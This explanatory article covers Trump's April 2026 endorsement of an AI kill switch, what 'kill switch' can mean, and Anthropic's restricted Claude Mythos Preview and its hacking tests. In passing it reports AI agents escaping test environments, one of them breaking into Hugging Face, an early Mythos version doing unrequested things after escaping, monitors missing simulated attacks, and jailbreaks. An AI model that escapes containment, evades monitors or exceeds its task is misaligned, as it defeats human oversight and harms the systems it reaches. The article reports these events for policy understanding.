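# Trump's April 2026 call for an AI kill switch

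## The remark in brief, and the terms needed to follow it

On 15 April 2026 the American television channel Fox Business broadcast an interview in which Maria Bartiromo, the presenter of *Mornings with Maria*, asked President Donald Trump whether government should have safeguards on AI, such as a kill switch for some AI agents. Trump answered "There should be". The interview was mostly about Iran, taxes and the economy. *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (Chiacu and Heavey, Reuters, 2026) reports that Fox Business had taped it the day before. The remark drew notice because Trump's administration had until then argued against most regulation of AI. Within days of taking office he had revoked President Biden's order on AI safeguards (WVXU, 2026), and his officials later dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute.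 Fortune (2026) wrote in May that his technology advisers had criticised the safety work of the Biden years as overly burdensome.

Bartiromo's question came from a worry about banks. In the transcript published as Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026), she cited reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had called the major banks to an emergency meeting. The meeting was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic had announced it that month but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had tried it and reported "a step up over previous frontier models". The Future of Life Institute's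 *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quoted that finding the day after the broadcast.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output. It learns its behaviour from data, instead of having programmers write it line by line, and stores what it learns as a list of numbers called the model weights. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that there are billions of these numbers and, most importantly for switching a model off, that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

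When someone chats with Claude on a phone, the phone sends the text to servers that Anthropic controls, the model runs there, and the servers send back the answer. The user does not have the weights, so Anthropic can cut off that person's access immediately.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. In November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about what Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could do on his laptop. Alibaba can't switch off that copy and may not even know it exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. If that gap holds, an ability that only a closed model had in April 2026 would appear in an open-weight model between July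 2026 and April 2027.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same words. Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model when Anthropic announced it. The label is relative, so an unchanged model can lose it when better ones come out.

An AI agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs or using websites, to complete a task. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot how to pay an electricity bill, it writes out the steps. An agent with the person's password can open the bank's website and pay the bill itself. Casper and colleagues see this capacity to act directly on other systems as what sets agents apart from earlier generative AI. Because an agent doesn't leave the steps for a person to carry out, it can misread the bill and send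 the money before anyone has time to notice the error.

### Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to gain access or cause damage. For example, suppose a bank's website shows each customer's statement at an address ending in the account number, but the programmers forgot to check who is asking. A customer could then read a stranger's statement by changing the last digit. Most vulnerabilities in important software take far more skill to find. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers so that they can fix them first.

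A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its developer's limits. A model might refuse to write a program that breaks into a bank's network, then write the same program for a user who describes it as homework for a security class. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrower ones, which extract some information in specific circumstances. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent the narrower kind completely.

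It can be hard to tell whether a prompt is a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the one in dispute in June 2026 was a request for a model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A bank's own security staff might make the same request.

### Export controls and executive orders

An export control is a US rule that requires a government licence before anyone supplies a technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department, the federal department for trade and industry, administers the controls relevant here. "Export" covers more than shipping goods abroad. If an American at a California laboratory shows the design of a controlled device to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and Rozenshtein explains that the rule applies to intangible technology as well as to objects.

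Until 2026 the government applied these rules to AI almost entirely by controlling chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison reposted.

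An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, but it must rest on powers the president already has, and a successor can withdraw it, as Trump did with Biden's. A president could use one to tell government scientists to test new models, but not to make a private company switch a model off unless the Constitution or an existing law gave him that power. Trump's June 2026 order set up only a voluntary review of frontier models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026).

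### Three things called a kill switch

In the broadest sense, an AI kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system quickly. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes it as a mechanism, such as an emergency shutdown under human control or a permission control that revokes the system's internet access. Politicians and campaigners use the phrase more loosely, and can agree that there should be a kill switch while wanting quite different things.

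Some people use "kill switch" to mean a mechanism that the developer builds and operates. For example, MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

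Others mean a legal power to order a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, deals with the mechanism and the power in separate subsections. One would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. The other would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to use that ability after a serious incident. Congress could pass either part without the other, but a duty to maintain a switch would leave the decision to use it with the company, and a shutdown order would have little effect if the company had never built the means to carry it out.

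The phrase can also mean a control inside the chips or data centres on which models run. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a version of this to Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Trump had not mentioned chips, but Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes building highly superhuman AI, welcomed his remark and argued for controls of this kind. Aguirre said that software measures alone could not keep such systems under control, and that his institute had built prototypes of the hardware.

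Having one of these does not guarantee the others. An American company might run a model on its own servers and find that an agent based on it has started deleting customers' records. Its engineers could stop the agent in minutes. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial because "You literally unplug a cable." An official in Washington could only ask the company to stop the agent. If the company refused, perhaps because it read the evidence differently or because the model earned it money, the official would have no law written to compel it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, made this complaint about the June episode, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". It also pointed out that nothing required developers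 to keep a working means of intervention.

Legal authority can also exist without the technical means to carry it out. If Congress granted the power and an official ordered the maker of an open-weight model to shut it down, the maker could remove the model from its own servers, but every downloaded copy would keep running. A chip control might stop copies running on chips that had it, but somebody would still have to decide who may withhold the signal. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given point, who need not be the developer. A firm that rents out servers, for instance, could cut the power to a model it did not make.

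### The factory switch

The obvious comparison for an AI kill switch is the emergency stop on a factory machine. When a worker sees a sleeve caught in a press and hits the red button, the motor loses power and the press stops. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that automatically halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite these as the established precedent. The comparison works fairly well for one AI model on one company's servers.

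Shutting down an AI system gets harder as it spreads. Unlike a press, which stands in one place, a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so, as Scribner puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." Vermeer thought the local case trivial but called a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". People can also copy an AI system and send it to others, which they can't do with a press.

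An AI agent doing harm may look, to those watching it, much like one doing its job. Scribner reports a test in which Anthropic ran each of 40 simulated attacks past AI monitors ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. The attacks were built to be difficult, so the result does not measure how often monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour, but it does show that a working switch is of little use to people who do not know that they should press it.

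Shutting down an AI system can also disrupt far more people than stopping a press, which holds up one production line. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to ask, before issuing an order, which measure would halt the incident with the least disruption and who controls it. Another difference is that a press does not act to keep itself running, while researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. Nitzberg, who offered Hall the factory comparison, called the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

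### Principal dates, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI safeguards | WVXU |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release | Chiacu and Heavey |
| 15 April 2026 | Fox Business broadcasts Trump's "There should be" | Senate Democrats |
| 2 June 2026 | The White House adopts a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release | Transformer |
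| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both for all users | Anthropic |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the controls | Willison |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents escape a test environment and break into a system at Hugging Face, an AI platform company | Giella |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Office of Congressman Ted Lieu |
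| September 2026 | The Senate blocks Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Giella |
| November 2026 | Democrats win control of both houses of Congress | Giella |

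## What Trump was asked and what he answered

Bartiromo interviewed Trump on Tuesday 14 April 2026, and they spent little of the time on AI. The transcript from Senate Democrats, supplied by CQ Factbase, begins with the American blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and ends with the Artemis II flight around the moon. In between, they discussed oil prices, tax refunds, the border, NATO and Trump's quarrel with Jerome Powell. Bartiromo raised AI all three times it came up.

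### The AI passages in order

Bartiromo first mentioned AI, along with space, as a field in which China wanted to beat the United States. Trump replied that America wanted to beat China too, and that it was leading in AI "because of me". He said AI companies needed more electricity for their data centres than the public grid could handle, so he had let them build their own power plants, which would feed their surplus back into the grid. He recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, "congratulations, you're in the electric business."

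Bartiromo had said in that exchange that she wanted to ask about AI, but the conversation turned to the war with Iran, NATO, British oil fields, Italy and Greenland. Eventually she told him she had to ask because the question mattered to her audience. She described the reports of the emergency meeting with the banks and the worry that attackers could break in faster than the banks could respond. She then asked whether he saw this as a systemic threat, meaning a danger to the whole banking system.

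"Not systemic, we'll work it out," Trump said. He talked about the money AI was bringing into the country and the cures it would find. He acknowledged that it had "some bad aspects" and said twice that "we have to be careful with it", but did not say how. Bartiromo had mentioned Powell in her question, and halfway through his answer Trump switched from AI to Powell, calling him "a disaster" and complaining about the cost of the Federal Reserve's building works. He never named Anthropic or its model, Mythos, so it is unclear from his answer whether he had heard of the model before that day.

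Trump did not seem alarmed by hacking in general. Earlier in the interview, Bartiromo asked how he would respond to a major cyberattack that the FBI attributed to China, and he answered, "They do it to us, we do it to them, you know?"

She later tried to return to "the AI thing", but Trump talked over her about Thom Tillis, the Republican senator who was blocking his choice of a new Federal Reserve chair. On her next attempt, she said she wanted to "close the loop on AI" and asked whether, in a worst-case scenario, the technology could undermine confidence in the banking system. Trump said, "Yeah, probably," and added that it could also make the system "better and safer and more secure".

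That seems to conflict with his answer of "not systemic" a few minutes earlier. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers lose confidence and ask for their money on the same day. A loss of confidence in banks generally is therefore a systemic threat. Trump may have seen no conflict, since the earlier question was about the situation as he saw it and the later one was about a worst case. He had just conceded that serious harm was possible when Bartiromo asked about a kill switch.

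### The kill-switch question

Bartiromo asked, "So, should government have some safeguards?" Without waiting for a reply, she added, "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?"

Trump answered, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." He said America was leading China by a lot and was building plants that nobody had imagined before, probably meaning the data centres and their power stations. He also said that AI would be bigger than the internet, that there were always difficulties at this stage of something, and that AI could make banking, which she had mentioned, bigger, safer and more efficient. The answer is 71 words long in the transcript, and only the first three respond to her question.

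It matters which question Trump was answering with those three words, because a kill switch is one particular and rather drastic safeguard. A safeguard could be almost anything, such as a test before release, a duty to report accidents, or a rule that banks must repair their software within a week. His wording fits the kill switch question better, since "there should be" repeats the opening words of "should there be a kill switch", while the natural reply to "should government have some safeguards" is "it should" or "yes". But people don't always match their grammar to the question when they are talking, and he may have meant to say yes to both. Chiacu and Heavey combined the two in their report for Reuters, treating the kill switch as an example of a safeguard.

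If Trump was answering the kill-switch question, he agreed to less than it might seem. Bartiromo asked what safeguards government should have, but when she asked about the kill switch, she did not mention government or anyone else who might hold it. Anthropic could already cut off any customer who used a model on its servers. Someone who thought this was enough, and that the federal government should stay out of it, could also have said "There should be".

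The phrase "some of these AI agents" is vague too. Until then Bartiromo had been talking about a model that criminals might use to break into banks, and had not mentioned agents. She could have meant an agent that hackers send into a bank's network, or one that a bank runs itself and that starts making payments nobody asked for. The bank could stop its own agent, but it might not know where a hacker's agent was running. Perhaps she used "agents" loosely to mean AI. Trump did not ask which agents she meant.

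Trump himself never used the term "kill switch" in the interview. He did not name a mechanism, an agency to operate it or a law to require it. He and the interviewer were discussing the danger to banks. Neither mentioned a threat to humanity, or an AI system that resists being turned off, which is what many researchers and campaigners have in mind when they talk about kill switches.

### What he had said about AI's dangers before

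Trump had sounded much more frightened of AI in an interview with Bartiromo published on 2 February 2024, when he was running for president. He called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything", because there was "no real solution". According to The Hill's *Trump: AI 'maybe the most dangerous thing out there'* (2024), Bartiromo had asked him about a central bank digital currency, which is electronic money that a central bank would issue directly. Trump called the currency "very dangerous" as well, because "One day you don't have any money in your account", and then brought up AI himself as his other worry.

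In the 2024 interview, as in the 2026 one, Trump spoke about both AI and a fear about people's bank accounts, but in 2024 he did not connect them. He feared that the digital currency would make the money disappear, and he complained that AI could produce convincing fakes. He had seen a video in which he appeared to endorse a product he had never endorsed, and he could not tell it from a real one. CoinDesk (2024) quotes him as adding, "You can get that into wars and other things." The week before, voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote, so such fakes were in the news.

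"Something has to be done about this," he told Bartiromo, "and it has to be done fast." According to The Washington Times (2024), he also said this was a problem "they better get working on right now". He didn't say who "they" were or what they should do. A kill switch would have been little help against the kind of fake video he was describing, because stopping the program that made a video doesn't stop people from sharing it.

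In June 2024 he expanded on the same fear on YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024) describes his scenario, in which a fake video shows an American president announcing that thirteen nuclear missiles will land in 12 minutes and 59 seconds, and a rival leader believes it and fires first. Trump had asked Elon Musk whether that leader would have any way to tell the video was fake, and Musk had reportedly said there was none. On the podcast Trump also called AI a "superpower", said that America had "to take the lead over China", and worried that environmentalists' objections to AI's energy use would hold the country back.

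*TIME* quotes Trump as calling AI's abilities "alarming". A longer quotation in the Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) suggests that he got the word from Paul: "you use the word alarming: it is alarming!" He went on to explain that he was alarmed by a fake so good that even a lip reader would have found it perfect.

On 25 January 2025, five days after Trump returned to office, a reporter on Air Force One asked him whether he was concerned about the risks to humanity from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The American Presidency Project's *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2025) records him as saying that there are always risks, and that the first question he asks is "How do you absolve yourself from mistakes". He said AI "could be the rabbit that gets away. We're not going to let that happen." Then he talked about leading the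 field and the electricity it would need.

Trump's phrase about the rabbit is weak evidence that he feared a runaway AI, because the rabbit could also mean the lead in AI. After a question about risks to humanity, the natural reading is an AI system that escapes human control. But at another exchange that January, on a day when share prices fell because of a Chinese advance in AI, a reporter reminded Trump that he talked about "chasing the rabbit" and asked whether it would now get away, leaving America "at risk of losing AI supremacy". The reporter evidently took the rabbit to be the lead in AI. In The American Presidency Project's version of the exchange, Trump did not correct him, and replied that other companies would soon announce something better.

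As president, he usually mentioned the dangers of AI in passing. In a July 2025 speech on AI reported by Fox News (2025), he warned instead about overregulation: "If you regulate [AI] too much, you kill the source of American genius". That September he told the United Nations that AI might help check whether countries were developing forbidden weapons. The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025) quotes him as saying that people thought it could be "one of the great things ever" but also dangerous. The same month he dismissed a video of a bag falling from a White House window as probably AI-generated. Cancryn (2025) reported for CNN that he called such fakes "a little bit scary" but also saw a use for them: "If something happens, really bad, just blame AI".

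On 4 February 2026, ten weeks before the Bartiromo interview, Tom Llamas of NBC News asked Trump about this more directly. In Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Tom Llamas of NBC News* (2026), Llamas says that the heads of some AI companies want guardrails and that AI could get out of control, and asks whether this worries him. Trump answered that as president he was responsible for everything. He said AI would be the greatest producer of jobs and great for the military and medicine, and that there would be "probably some bad too". He neither endorsed nor rejected guardrails.

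### Endorsement or politeness

Trump's April answer can be read as support for a power to shut AI systems down. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the remark the day after the broadcast and presented it as support for a kill switch. The wording gives this reading some support. Trump said there should be one, not just that he would look into it or that some people thought so, and he had insisted a few minutes earlier that AI needed care.

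Trump did not agree with everything Bartiromo put to him. He rejected her word "systemic", and he refused when she suggested that dropping the criminal investigation of Powell might be the easiest way to get him out. If he had disliked the idea of a kill switch, he could have said so or changed the subject, as he had with Llamas in February. Between the two interviews, Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release, which may have changed his mind. The comparison with February is imperfect, though, because Llamas asked whether he was worried and Bartiromo asked whether something should exist.

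The other reading is that he was being agreeable. Bartiromo had just got him to agree that AI might undermine confidence in the banks, and then asked whether there should be a way to turn some of it off. It is hard to imagine a politician saying no to that on television. He agreed and moved on, as he had after saying "Yeah, probably" a moment before. He then mostly repeated earlier material. He had also said in the NBC interview that America was leading China by a lot, that AI companies were building their own power plants, and that AI would be bigger than the internet. He did much the same in July, when he told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, "We're looking at controls" and went straight on to China.

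The contrast with the Logan Paul podcast seems to me the best evidence for this second reading.

In both conversations, an interviewer supplied the word and Trump accepted it. He added nothing about "kill switch", but he elaborated on "alarming" by describing the lips, the voice and the missiles, because he had seen and thought about fake videos.

The exchange probably shows, at most, that Trump sincerely believed there should be a kill switch, perhaps without having given it much thought. He accepted the idea in public when he could have avoided it, but he proposed nothing. His answer endorses a government power to order shutdowns only if the word "government" in Bartiromo's question about safeguards also applies to her question about the switch. Many listeners would make that connection without noticing, and Trump may have too, but his words don't require it. They also leave open whether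 he would have signed a law creating such a power, and what he pictured when he heard "kill switch". Bartiromo might have found out by asking who should hold the switch, but she asked about the midterm elections instead.

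## Claude Mythos Preview: its abilities and its restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a week before Bartiromo interviewed Trump. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but would give it to selected organisations for defensive work.

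Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, like the other Claude models, and Anthropic did not train it specifically to break into computers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, and that the same improvements made it better at repairing software flaws.

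Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. It described the check in its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests. This was Anthropic's first system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to hold the model back. The company judged the catastrophic risks under that policy to be low, and withheld the model largely because of what it could do to software.

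### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to use it to get something useful, such as a password file. Security researchers call the program or input that takes advantage of the flaw an exploit. Some flaws are very hard to exploit.

For example, Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on. FFmpeg divides each picture into parts and keeps a table of which part each block belongs to. It used the number 65,535 to mean that a block belonged to no part yet. Ordinary videos have only a handful of parts, so nobody noticed that a video with enough parts could have a real one with that number. FFmpeg would then confuse the two and crash. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. But Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical,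 and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Important systems usually have several layers of protection, so attackers often need more than one flaw. One flaw might let them change data in the computer's memory, but they would need another to find the data worth changing. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos combined two, three or four flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, into a working exploit.

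The researchers gave the model little help. They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to check. It then either reported finding nothing or described a flaw and supplied an exploit to demonstrate it. The researchers ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Finally, another copy of the model judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

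People still chose the software, built this set-up and checked the most serious reports. With some web browsers, the model found and combined the flaws on its own, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe. When it searched FreeBSD, another operating system, nobody intervened after the first request. After several hours, it had found a 17-year-old flaw and written an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of some servers. An outside company had got Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

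Users did not need to be security experts either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening to find serious flaws of this kind, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

### How it compared with earlier Claude models

The gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 was much wider for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 cases.

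Mythos's 181 successes relied on only a few flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's system card reports that almost every successful run used the same two, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, has since repaired. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code if it misbehaves. When Anthropic removed the two most-used flaws, Mythos still did better than the older models. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

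Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause from one to five, with five giving the attacker complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was three, which it reached once. Mythos reached grade five on ten fully patched programs. The gap was narrower on CyberGym, a public test in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a rough description. Mythos scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.

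These searches were fairly cheap for what they found. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker on the internet crash any machine running OpenBSD.

Mythos found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them because of Linux's layered defences. Its successful Linux exploits started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. Outside testers working with an early version for Anthropic reported that it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. In a different test, an early version escaped a restricted environment after it was told to try, and then did things nobody had asked for.

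In April, readers had to take much of this on trust. Software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic would not describe the rest. For some of them it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the unpublished report, so that people could later check that the report existed in April. It also hired security contractors to review reports by hand. In 89 per cent of 198 cases, their severity rating matched the model's exactly.

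### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests rather than relying on claims by the company selling the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours.

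Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a higher one.

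The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff and lacked the defensive software that companies often install. The model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, whereas staff at a real company might respond to an alarm by disconnecting the machine before the attack could continue. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

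The institute also tested Mythos on "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos did not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that it had to cross first, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment. On separate expert-level exercises, each testing one skill, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time. No model could do any of these a year earlier.

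AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, Anthropic had given this stronger version to its partners in April. The well-known figure of 3 in 10 for the earlier version therefore understates the capability of the model those partners had.

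### Who got access, and why

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

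Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They could search their own software and open-source software, which many companies use but often only a few volunteers maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

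Anthropic monitored how the partners used the model, but its filters did not block suspicious requests as they would in a public release. A defender testing a bank's network may need to write an exploit, and a filter that stopped criminals from doing so would often stop the defender too. Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy users instead.

The argument for giving defenders the model first was that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some might be less careful. Early access would let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Carlini and colleagues compared such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defence. The researchers expected the same of AI in the long run, though they thought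 attackers might have the advantage at first if companies released such models carelessly.

The restricted release also left some defenders without the model. Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws, often for a reward, did not get Mythos either. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

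Mosk compared the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology companies that could not use Mythos. The companies with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese companies. Publishing a flaw can help attackers, but Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share of flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds, although the number they used did not change. This suggests that the extra disclosures did no harm, but it is weaker evidence that they prevented attacks.

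### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some people suspected that Anthropic had other reasons for the restricted release. The developer swelljoe (2026) guessed in *Will It Mythos?* that the model was too expensive to offer widely while Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for its maker, whether or not the claim is true. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post on an Airbus blog, Jowers (2026) advised security teams to focus on the extra work such tools would create for them rather than the marketing.

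There was evidence that other models could find many of the same flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a search tool that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw Mythos had already found in wolfSSL, a library for encrypting connections. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39.

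The sceptics' strongest example may be curl, a tool for transferring data whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it among thousands of files. To test other models, swelljoe collected nine flaws that Mythos had found, and notes that several models could identify every one when told where to look and what to look for. Someone searching new software has no such directions. The wolfSSL result is harder to dismiss, but it is one flaw, and the researchers chose it knowing that Mythos had found something there.

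Most of this evidence is about finding flaws, but Anthropic was more worried about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. The curl result doesn't address this concern, because a model has to find a serious flaw before it can show what it can do with one.

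In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and on exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported many more flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The same caution applies to Mosk's results. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which saves people a lot of checking.

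Another objection was that OpenAI had released a comparable model without disaster. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level and that it too completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. But that comparison used the weaker, early version of Mythos. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component, Mosk gives Mythos Preview 57.2 and GPT-5.5 40.7. OpenAI also restricted high-risk hacking requests in the public version, so the lack of a disaster after its release is weak evidence of what would have happened without those restrictions.

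Before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that the cases differ because OpenAI was acting on a general fear of the unknown, while Anthropic could name the danger. He thought a general release would have given attackers new exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. That is probably an overstatement, given what happened with curl and with remote attacks on Linux. Evidence from the exploit tests and from AISI gives good support to the more modest claim that a general release would have made many attacks much easier.

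None of this rules out the suspicion about cost. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model based on the same technology, for public sale with extra restrictions. The timing fits the company's statement in April that it needed better safeguards before a wide release, but it would fit equally well if the company had spent those two months getting more computing capacity.

### What anyone could use by December 2026

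Some people thought as early as June that withholding Mythos had become pointless, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The Chinese company Z.ai had just released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that two security companies found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

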